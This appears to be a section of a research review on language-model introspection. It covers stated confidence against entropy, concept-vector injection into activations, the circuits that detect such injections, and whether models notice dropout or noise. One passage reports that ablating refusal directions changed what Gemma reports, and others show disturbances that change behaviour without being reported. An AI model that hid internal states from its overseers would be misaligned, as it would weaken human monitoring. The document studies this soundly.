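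### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

Verbalised confidence has a source inside the model, at least in the cases researchers have traced. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier short answers and asked it to rate its confidence. The ratings were fairly informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

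Kumaran and colleagues found that the model collects information about the answer at the line break that follows it, around layers 21 to 25. The information then moves to the position where the model states its confidence. It has its strongest effect there around layers 30 to 35, which leaves plenty of layers to turn the information into words. To check that the line break held confidence and not just the content of the answer, they copied its activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence trial did not lower it.

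On this evidence, the stated confidence is grounded in something in the network, though apparently not in entropy. Steering had no effect at the position whose final vector produces the answer's first token and so determines that token's entropy. The representation at the line break also explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities could not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question, not only how readily it generated the words. They acknowledge that this stored assessment may be only one of several overlapping routes to the stated confidence.

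How the question is phrased greatly affects the answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain and recorded how often it claimed certainty. It did so 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it had to give a number, as it would when reporting entropy in nats. Most of its numerical claims of certainty were at the top of the scale.

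### Stated confidence against measured entropy

Machine translation is a good place to compare these quantities, because most sentences have several correct translations. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared token probability and entropy with five ways of asking a model how confident it is in each part of a translation. The study used two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translating from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors. Each model had 534 test sentences per language.

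One method prompted the model to list the parts it was not confident about. The others prompted it to rate each word or token, with either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The table gives averages over the five languages, with Aya23 first and Llama3-70B second.

| Measure | Error detection (F1) | Calibration error | Correlation with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
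| Token probability | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.10 | – |
| Token entropy | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.05 | – |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.05 / 0.11 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.17 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.13 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.23 | −0.07 / 0.08 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.04 / −0.03 |

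F1 combines the share of real errors that a measure finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.04 and 0.06, so all the measures were weak but better than guessing. Asking the model did somewhat better than measuring for Llama, but for Aya the best stated measure only matched entropy. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had the lowest average error for both models.

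The last column, which is the most relevant to self-report, gives rank correlations between the model's stated confidence and its entropy. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ordered the tokens identically from least to most uncertain, and 0 would mean no relationship. The best averages were 0.13 and 0.17, which Marashian and colleagues describe as little to no correlation. Stated confidence and entropy were about equally useful for finding errors, but they ranked the tokens very differently, so stated confidence would usually be a misleading substitute for entropy.

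This does not show that the models cannot access their entropy. To avoid bias, Marashian and colleagues asked about confidence in a separate prompt and did not tell the model that the translation was its own. The keys and values from the original translation were therefore unavailable, and the model had to judge the finished text as an outside observer would. The question was also about correctness rather than entropy, so even a model with perfect access to its entropy could reasonably have given an answer that did not match it.

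The scores were also coarse, which left little room to express fine differences between tokens. The models could have given any number between 0 and 1, but every score was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya's word scores were multiples of 0.2.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies, some of which favoured stated confidence, others token probability or agreement between sampled answers. It shows that which one performs best can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are the same. The translation results are therefore best taken as evidence that the two signals differ, and only as weak evidence about which is better.

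### Asking for the number itself

No published study appears to have compared a language model's numerical report of the entropy of its own next-token distribution with the logged value. This is odd, because anyone with an open model could easily run the experiment.

Several studies come close to testing whether models can report their own entropy. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' measured probabilities with their answers to direct questions, first about grammar and then about which words come next, and found no evidence of introspection. Introspection is hard to test partly because models trained on similar text make similar predictions. A model's answer can match its own probabilities simply because both match ordinary English. The study therefore included scrambled text, on which models are less likely to agree with one another.

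In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. In one task, the model had to name a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its reply to a prompt without writing the reply. The models were right about 55% of the time on average. In another task, the model estimated how often it would choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. One could calculate an entropy from this estimate, but it would be the entropy of the model's final decisions, not of its next token. The paper leaves reports about internal activations to future work.

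*SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could summarise in words the range of answers they might give to a question, including which were most likely. The paper recommends explicitly sampling several answers to get an accurate picture. This works, but the model then gets the information by reading the samples, as anyone else could. Studies of sampling temperature, a related quantity, have also found no advantage for the model that wrote the text.

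Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) came closest to getting a model to report its entropy as a number, in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, computed an entropy from how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted it into a probability of being wrong. They then asked the model how likely its answer was to be wrong. Before any extra training, the correlation between the model's estimates and the entropy-based probabilities was 0.03. It rose to 0.17 when the model reasoned first, and to 0.67 when the model was trained to match those probabilities.

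The last figure shows that a model can learn to give useful numbers, though not necessarily by consulting its own state. Jenane and colleagues also trained a version with a reward based only on whether its answers were right, not on entropy, and its correlation with the same target was 0.52. Much of the agreement could therefore come from learning which questions are hard. The untrained result of 0.03 is weak evidence about next-token entropy, because the target was a property of many sampled answers.

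Aya and Llama rated their words in steps of 0.1 or 0.2, so an experiment on next-token entropy itself would need test tokens whose entropy varies by much more than that. The question would also have to identify a specific token, because an answer about the whole reply could reflect the topic's difficulty.

Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found this effect with numerical self-ratings of emotion-like states. The ratings mostly followed the state after the question and did not track the one before it. Entropy avoids part of this problem, because later text cannot alter the logged entropy of an earlier token. But the model could still base its answer on its uncertainty when it answers. The experimenter would need to log the entropy at both points and choose cases where the two values differ.

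## Activation norms and the detection of injected signals

Later layers can respond to the length of an activation much sooner than to the entropy of the prediction. But the normal length depends on the layer, because activations in the residual stream usually get longer as they pass through the network. A vector that is unusually long for an early layer could be unusually short for a late one.

### What sets a norm in ordinary running

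The stream grows because each layer adds to it. In most models, each step works from a normalised copy, so the size of its output does not depend directly on how long the stream has become. Suppose the starting vector and every addition have length s, and each addition is at right angles to the sum of everything before it. After n additions, the length is

s√(n + 1)

With 156 additions, as in Microsoft's model, the vector would grow to about 12.5 times its starting length. In real networks, though, some steps add much longer vectors than others, and some partly cancel what earlier steps added.

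Activation norms also depend on the type of token. In many transformers, the vector for the first token, and sometimes for a full stop or line break, develops a few entries that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. A common explanation is that attention heads attend to these positions when no earlier token is relevant. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, the first token's vector is the same whatever text follows it. Its huge norm therefore carries no information about the conversation.

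A few large entries can almost entirely determine a vector's norm. If a vector has 4,096 entries and each is 1 or −1, its norm is 64. Changing one entry to 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,002. Doubling all the other entries then raises it only to about 1,008.

To judge whether a norm is unusual, an engineer would have to collect norms from ordinary text at the same layer and for the same kind of token. If these averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a norm of 80 would be two standard deviations above the average.

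### Disturbances instead of norms

No published study appears to have asked a language model to state the norm of one of its unaltered activations, or even whether it was larger than usual. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They labelled sentences 1 or 0 according to where a model's activations fell along a chosen direction in its activation space. After seeing labelled examples, the model had to supply the label itself. A position along one direction is only one component of a vector with thousands of dimensions, so it gives little information about the vector's norm. The model may also have worked out the labels from what the sentences meant, as Jack Lindsey points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

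The rest of the evidence concerns disturbances, usually injections. How strong an injection is depends on the length of the activation that receives it, so Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, set the strength separately at each position. If h is the activation and v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h + α‖h‖v

At α = 1, the injected vector is as long as the activation itself. The length of the result is

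‖h‖√(1 + α² + 2α cos θ)

where θ is the angle between h and v. At right angles, an injection with α = 1 makes the activation 41% longer. At 120 degrees, it leaves the length unchanged and turns the activation by 60 degrees. A model could therefore detect an injection without having any information about length.

Other researchers measure strength differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Lindsey multiplies the raw concept vector by the strength, so the length of the added vector varies between concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues do the same in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Their concept vectors for Gemma3-27B have an average length of 4,664, so their usual strength of 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, an early version of *Detecting the Disturbance*, scaled every vector to length 1 before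 multiplying it by the strength. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they classed a length of 16 as "very strong".

### Concept injection in Claude

Most later experiments follow Lindsey's design. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by asking the model to talk about the word, recording the activation just before the reply, and subtracting the average for 100 other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

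Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. The production versions of Claude made no false claims in 100 control trials without an injection. The same injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

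The explanation in the prompt seems to have mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to recognise the injection in only two of 50 replies.

Making an injected vector longer did little to make up for a random direction. The model did not notice random vectors until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. It detected concept vectors more often at strength 2, even though a detection counted only if the model also named the concept.

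Lindsey suggests that the model may have an anomaly detector, a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what is normal for the context. A single layer could detect departures from one fixed baseline if it had a neuron for each direction of departure. The model's mechanism would have to be more complicated, because normal activations depend on the prompt. It may also cover only some directions, since the model detected some concepts more readily than others. Nobody injected concepts during training, so Lindsey assumes that any such mechanism developed for another purpose, but does not know which one.

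### Can a model grade the strength?

A model that responds to the size of a disturbance might be able to report that size. Hahami and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had injected a thought and asked it to classify the injection's strength as weak (1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 or more). The model was right 70% of the time in the best setting, compared with 25% by chance. They conclude that the model can reliably classify strength.

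The design does not support that conclusion, because the strength in the best setting was always 9 and the right answer was therefore always "moderate". A model that gave this answer every time, with no access to its activations, would have scored 100%. The setting was also selected from 24 combinations of layer, strength and vector type. Across all of them, the model was right 18.3% of the time. This is below chance, but the grading counted incoherent replies as wrong, so the figure may underestimate what the model could do.

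Accuracy rose when the vector was injected in a later layer, which Hahami and colleagues found surprising because fewer layers remained to process it. One possible reason is that the residual stream has a larger norm there, so a vector of fixed norm disturbs it less and leaves more replies coherent. The prompt also gave no typical activation norm, so the model had nothing to compare a strength of 9 with. A better test would vary the strength at a fixed layer and check whether the model's ratings rise with it.

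The model was also poor at naming the injected concept. With Lindsey's prompt, it detected and named the concept in 20% of trials in the best setting, the same rate as Claude, but only 3.3% across all settings. When it had to choose the concept from a list, its best scores were 18% with ten options and 56% with two, both close to chance. When Hahami and colleagues injected two concepts at once, it never named both.

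Its "yes" answers were also weak evidence of detection, since Hahami and colleagues later found a general shift towards "yes". Their ten-sentence task avoids that problem.

### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither falsely claimed to detect one in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But the rate at which they correctly named the injected concept did not exceed 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama at any layer.

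The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected. About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. The timing of the answers supports this, since Qwen's wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct names took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The injection was still active while the model wrote, so it may have gradually pushed the right word into the reply. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at middle and late layers.

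Some of the "yes" answers were not detections. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where Qwen said "yes" clearly more often about itself. Even there, at one layer and injection strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It said "yes" more often when asked about an injection into itself, so this willingness to affirm strange claims explains only part of the effect.

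A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the trials covered layers 70 to 100 and counted as successes only if the model also named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30 and the lowest at layer 70, and by layer 80 the model named the concept correctly in only 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes. The trials in the post also used a compressed version of the model and only two concepts.

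### A circuit for noticing

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts and 100 trials for each. With an injection at layer 37 of 62, the average detection rate was 38%, with no false alarms. The rate varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time, including garlic in every trial, and never detected 63 others, including silk.

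In the first stage of the circuit, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features together suppress the late "gate" features, which form the second stage and favour "no" by default. This suppression makes "yes" more likely. The carriers are most common in the layer just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger along the directions it responds to. Some are specific to a topic, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to many concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the injection's effect on the carriers, activity in the most important gate roughly doubled.

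No small group of carriers was essential, but the feed-forward step at layer 45 had a particularly large effect. Replacing its output with the average output it produces when nothing is injected reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much, but Zou and colleagues found small groups of heads that did in a different task. They gave three smaller models ten labelled tokens and asked which one had been altered, with "none" as another option. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. In both studies, detecting a disturbance was partly separate from saying what or where it was, although the model components involved differed.

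### When detection appears in training

The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out when in training this changes. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still reported detection more often in trials without an injection than in trials with one. It first distinguished the two after direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The detection rate was then 9.8 percentage points above the false alarm rate, which had fallen to about zero.

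Training the fine-tuned checkpoint on 5,000 pairs of replies reproduced the change, with a difference of 14.4 points. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected replies almost eliminated the difference. Training only on the preferred replies did not work either, so the contrast between good and bad replies seems to matter. The subject did not matter much, since pairs from any one area, such as code or multilingual text, produced some improvement.

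This seems to conflict with Rubin and colleagues' finding that an OLMo base model could usually locate an altered sentence, but their task always included one. A base model could be sensitive to a disturbance and still have no reliable threshold for saying "yes". Preference training may provide that threshold, which would be consistent with the much weaker gates in Gemma's base model.

Training can also make a model less likely to report what it detects. Macar and colleagues removed the directions in Gemma's activations that lead it to refuse harmful requests. At strength 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

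Whether the ordinary model gave false alarms also depended on details of the prompt. It gave none when prompts were labelled "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but with the label "Trial 30" it reliably claimed to detect apples when nothing had been injected.

### The entropy explanation

In the forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan offers a simpler explanation. An injection makes the model less certain of its answer, and so less likely to give its usual "no". If the model happens to say "yes", the still-active vector makes the concept's name a likely next word. On this account, the model could appear to report an injected thought without detecting one.

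Sridharan tested 14 open models from five families with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The first test measured how far an injection moved the logit for "yes" relative to the logit for "no", both on a question about injected thoughts and on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The same logit shift can change the probability of "yes" by very different amounts, depending on the starting gap. If these are the only two answers, a shift of 3 from a gap of −8 raises the probability from 0.03% to 0.7%, while the same shift from −2 raises it from 12% to 73%. This could explain why Lindsey saw no increase in "yes" answers to factual questions.

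On average, answers to the question about injected thoughts and answers to the factual questions shifted by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.013 logits, but the difference varied greatly between models. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, answers about injected thoughts shifted 4.14 logits further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, they shifted 2.83 logits less. The near-zero average therefore does not show that every model lacks the ability to detect injected thoughts.

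The starting gap between "yes" and "no" predicted much of the movement. Questions with a strong initial "no" moved furthest towards "yes", as expected if injections shrank every gap towards zero. Sridharan tested this by reversing the questions, asking for example whether the Earth is round. A general preference for "yes" would strengthen the correct answer, while a shrinking gap would weaken it. Several models fit the shrinking explanation, but others did not. One Qwen model became more likely to answer "yes" after an injection when asked whether this was a control trial with *no* injection.

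In another test, Sridharan asked models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two conditions. Sridharan takes this as evidence against introspection, but Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts the same result, because a model that notices only that something is unusual would respond to any injected concept. The two sides agree on much of the evidence and disagree partly about whether detecting an unspecified anomaly counts as introspection.

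The entropy explanation does not account for all the results. Shrinking the gap between "yes" and "no" can make them equally likely, but cannot by itself make "yes" the more likely answer. Yet Gemma detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials. In Lederman and Mahowald's two models, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple factual questions, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Greater uncertainty also does not explain how a model can identify which of ten sentences or tokens someone altered.

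It may still explain many "yes" answers, especially in models that have not passed such tests. Ferrara found a related effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model gave the same answer every time he asked whether anything had changed, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention. Confidence separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. An observer could use this signal to detect some interventions even though the model does not report them.

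Sridharan's evidence is also narrower than the title suggests. The tests measured the gap between two answers, and Sridharan leaves the entropy of the full next-token distribution to future work. A commenter on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* noted that the tests did not include Claude. If the explanation is right, some reports of "injected thoughts" are side effects of higher entropy. The model would describe an injected thought, but its answer would depend on its uncertainty.

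A disturbance can also affect a model's behaviour without leading to a report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a vector representing pain into a model. The vector changed the model's behaviour and could still be decoded where the model formed its answer, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

### Size and direction

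A detector of norms would respond to a vector's length regardless of its direction, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. The three models that Zou and colleagues tested located concept injections 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance. Macar and colleagues also found that a concept vector's length barely predicted how often Gemma detected it. The correlation was −0.15, or +0.16 after they controlled for the direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones.

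Very large injections may work in almost any direction. Rubin and colleagues' model was right in 89.6% of trials, half of which used random vectors four times as long as a typical activation. Even if it was right in every trial that used a concept vector, it must have located about 79% of the random ones.

Gemma's gates are the best evidence that a model's response depends on the size of a disturbance. The most important gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as researchers move the activations further either way along a concept's direction. Its activity correlates with the strength of the injection at −0.85. The circuit therefore carries graded information about size, although the model answers only "yes" or "no".

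The experiments show that models can sometimes notice an unusual state, and that in Gemma the internal response grows with the size of the change. They don't yet show that a model can report a norm, which would require its reports to track an activation's length even when the direction stayed the same and nobody had injected anything. Researchers could begin to test this by multiplying an activation by a positive constant, which changes its length but not its direction, and asking the model whether it was longer or shorter than usual.

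## Dropout and noise: what models recognise, and what is left after training

Dropout makes activations longer, as multiplying them by a constant would, but it also changes their direction. Dropout is a more realistic disturbance than an injected concept because some developers apply it during training. A user could ask a model whether dropout was on, which part of the text it affected, or which entries it set to zero. Experiments show that models can often answer the first two questions when researchers apply dropout to a single sentence. No model could answer the third in full, because the mask is too large.

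### The size of a mask

Consider a network with 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, which is typical of an open model with around 32 billion parameters. If dropout applies to the outputs of both steps in every layer, the mask for one token has

64 × 2 × 5,120 = 655,360

entries. At a low dropout rate most entries survive, so a mask can be compressed. The average number of bits needed for each entry is

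−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

where p is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1 this is 0.469 bits, or about 307,000 bits for the whole mask. At about 17 bits per written token, a model would have to write at least 18,000 tokens to describe the mask for a single token of the conversation.

The model would also lack most of the information needed to report dropout. Each step's output is added to a value already in the residual stream, so a dropped entry does not appear there as a zero. Suppose the existing value is 3 and the step's output for the same entry is 2. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 either removes the 2 or doubles it, so the stream ends up with 3 or 7. The stream would also hold 3 if the step's output had been 0, so a later layer cannot detect the dropout from that value.

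The dropout rate is a more reasonable thing to ask about, because it affects the whole vector in a predictable way.

### How dropout changes a vector

Rescaling preserves the average of each entry, but not the average of its square. An entry u_i of a step's output becomes u_i/(1−p) with probability 1−p and zero otherwise, so its expected square is

(1−p) · u_i²/(1−p)² = u_i²/(1−p)

Summing over all the entries gives an expected squared length of ‖u‖²/(1−p) for the whole vector. The output is typically about 5% longer than without dropout at a rate of 0.1, about 8% longer at the 0.15 that Microsoft AI used, and 41% longer at 0.5.

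The network then adds this output to the residual stream, r. For a given r and u, the expected squared length of the sum is

‖r + u‖² + (p/(1−p)) · ‖u‖²

The second term is the extra length due to dropout. The next normalisation layer scales the longer vector back to the standard size, which shrinks everything in it. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, calculated what this does to a neuron that takes the normalised vector as its input. Its average input is multiplied by

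1 / √(1 + κp/(1−p))

where κ is the mean square of the step's output divided by that of the stream after the addition. If κ is 0.5, the factor is 0.97 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.82 at a rate of 0.5. The calculation assumes a very wide vector whose entries come independently from one distribution, with an average other than zero. Real activations are less tidy, but the result shows that normalisation does not erase the effect of dropout. A later layer could respond to the change without any information about individual entries.

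Gaussian noise also makes vectors longer. It adds a separate random number to each entry, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and so increases the expected squared length of a vector with n entries by nσ². For any dropout rate, some value of σ produces the same expected squared length. For example, the vector (2, −1, 4, 3) has a squared length of 30. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 raises the expected value to 60, and so does noise with σ of about 2.7. A model that could detect only length could not distinguish dropout from noise in this case.

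The pattern is different, though. Noise disturbs every entry by the same typical amount, while dropout disturbs large entries most and leaves zeros unchanged. In principle, anything that processes the activations could detect this difference.

### Finding the altered sentence

The main evidence on whether models can report these disturbances comes from Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the co-authors. They tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to one sentence in the prompt, altering the attention and feed-forward outputs for each of its tokens at every layer. The rest of the prompt, including the question, ran normally.

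This design avoids a weakness of many concept-injection experiments, where the injected vector can itself push the concept's name into the reply. Dropout and noise are random and do not point towards any concept. The researchers applied them only to the target sentence, so information about them had to reach the answer through the cached keys and values. Each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, and the researchers recorded the most likely next token.

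In the first experiment, the prompt contained two copies of the same sentence, and the model had to say which copy the researchers had perturbed. Accuracy was at chance with no perturbation. As the perturbation got stronger, accuracy rose to about 80% or more for every model and to 100% for several. Short sentences were harder. Olmo3.1-32B scored below chance when the perturbation was weak because it answered "neither", although the question offered only the two sentences.

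A model might choose the perturbed sentence whatever the question. To test this, the researchers used two sentences on different topics, perturbed one, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The perturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 50%. Accuracy was almost perfect until the perturbation became very strong.

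The researchers used these two tests to set a range of strengths for each model. The range began where the model's choice between the two copies first differed from chance, and ended where accuracy on the easy questions fell below 95%. For the final version of Olmo3.1-32B, the dropout rate ranged from 0.26 to 0.66. The lower limit is well above the rates of 0.1 to 0.15 that developers have typically used in large language models. High accuracy within these ranges therefore does not show that a model would notice dropout at an ordinary training rate.

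Another possibility is that the perturbed sentence looks odd to the model, as a misspelt sentence would, and the model chooses whichever sentence it found less probable. Fornasiere and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens with and without a perturbation. Most models gave the second copy a higher probability when it was perturbed. That rules out the explanation that these models simply chose the less probable sentence, but they could still have used a consistent increase in probability as a clue.

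The researchers suggest that models may respond to how far activations are from those expected at a given layer and token. This resembles the anomaly detector that Lindsey proposed for injected concepts. They leave the idea for future work.

### Noticing without a comparison

The two-sentence test gave the model an undisturbed copy to compare with. A harder test showed the model only one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Some trials had no perturbation, so the test also measured false alarms.

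No model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time without perturbation, or more than 16.2% at the lowest strength in its range. At the highest strength, most models answered "yes" at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. In five of the eight models, the rate rose smoothly as the strength increased. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B performed less well.

Fornasiere and colleagues checked for a general tendency to say "yes" by asking twelve other questions after the same perturbations. The correct answer to four was "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French. The correct answer to another four was "yes", and the last four had no answer the model could know, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. When the correct answer was "no", no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and only Qwen3-32B and Olmo3.1-32B exceeded 6.4%. On the unanswerable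 questions, the rate of "yes" answers mostly reflected whether a model already tended to say "yes" or "no".

Agastya Sridharan objected that factual questions can hide a push towards "yes". The unanswerable questions address this objection, because the same push should be visible in answers to a question about a coin. Greater uncertainty alone cannot explain detection rates as high as 95.9%, since it would move them towards 50%.

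### Sensitivity and willingness to say "yes"

Olmo3.1-32B could find the perturbed sentence with high accuracy but rarely reported a perturbation when it saw only one sentence. This may be because its developers had trained it not to make claims about its internal states. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this explanation on versions of the model from each stage of training.

The base version said "yes" at chance level whether or not there was a perturbation, although it could choose between two copies almost perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, "yes" became more common as the perturbation got stronger. Direct preference optimisation then made "yes" less common at every strength, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly further. But preference optimisation reduced "yes" answers to the unanswerable questions even more. It made the model more inclined to say "no" whenever the answer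 was unclear, which counts against the idea that the model was trained specifically to deny perturbations.

The model therefore responded to dropout and noise one stage earlier than it did to injected concepts in Macar and colleagues' tests. The type of disturbance and the wording of the question may both matter.

The ability to choose between two copies appears late in pretraining. Across ten checkpoints from Olmo's first pretraining stage, accuracy stayed near chance until the last few, then rose. The model could answer easy comprehension questions about two sentences well before that, so it had already learned how to choose between A and B. The information was probably available earlier too, since Rubin and colleagues could decode an altered sentence's position even from an untrained network. The model seems to learn to connect the disturbance to its answer only late in pretraining. The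 exact timing is uncertain because the researchers set the perturbation strengths using the finished model, and early checkpoints may react differently to the same strengths.

### Telling dropout from noise

A model does not need to know what dropout is to notice a disturbance. In the most difficult experiment, the researchers perturbed one sentence and asked the model whether they had used dropout or noise. The prompt briefly described each option, using phrases such as "random neuron dropping", and the researchers randomised the order and lettering of the options.

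Most models did better than chance on average, but their accuracy often fell as the perturbation got stronger. If they were recognising the perturbation, their accuracy should have risen. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate at higher strengths for both dropout and noise.

Even for Qwen3-32B, the improvement was small when the options were "dropout" and "noise", because the model almost always chose "dropout".

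| Perturbation applied | Correct at lowest strength | Correct at highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |

With equal numbers of dropout and noise trials, these figures give an overall accuracy of 50% at the lowest strengths and 57% at the highest. Results with these labels alone would only weakly support the paper's claim that the model can distinguish the two. Stronger evidence comes from a test that replaced the labels with the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", between which the model had almost no preference. Accuracy again rose for both perturbations, and the model now identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time.

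A perturbation could also make a model favor one word over another for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the two Qwen models and asked them to choose between 50 other pairs of labels. The pairs included X and Y, vanilla and chocolate, invented words, and "dropout" and "noise" written backwards. None produced the same pattern, so it is unlikely that dropout just pushes the model towards the first label and noise towards the second.

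The control results also raise a question about how well the models understand the difference between dropout and noise. The control labels included the pairs "blanking" and "fuzzing", and "suppression" and "injection". Both pairs describe dropout and noise fairly well, so a model with a general understanding of the two operations might be expected to do well with them. The ability may depend on particular words. Only two models showed it, both from the same family, and Qwen3-14B, another member of that family, did not.

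### Learning the difference from examples

A model that cannot name a perturbation may still be able to learn to tell dropout from noise. The researchers gave the models up to nine pairs of labelled examples in the prompt, each with one sentence under dropout and one under noise, then asked them to classify a new sentence. Most models improved with more examples, and three averaged over 75% accuracy. Llama3.1-8B stayed at chance. Olmo3.1-32B averaged close to chance, although it did better as the dropout rate increased.

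With a single pair of examples, Qwen3-32B was close to chance when both perturbations were weak and at least 60% accurate when both were strong, so it was not just learning that one label meant the stronger perturbation.

To test whether the models were using prior knowledge of the words, the researchers swapped the labels, so that every dropout example was labelled "noise" and every noise example "dropout". This resembles the Stroop test in psychology, in which people are slower to name the ink colour when the word "blue" is printed in red. If the models were not using prior knowledge of the words, swapping the labels would make no difference.

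The models that could learn from correct labels also learned from swapped ones, though more slowly or less well, so much of what they learned was an arbitrary association between a type of perturbation and a word. For Qwen3-32B, the correct labels gave higher accuracy at most combinations of perturbation strengths. When the labels were X and Y, swapping them made much less difference, and which assignment worked better depended on which perturbation was stronger. Gemma4-31B showed a similar but much weaker advantage for the correct labels, even though it had not convincingly named the perturbations without examples.

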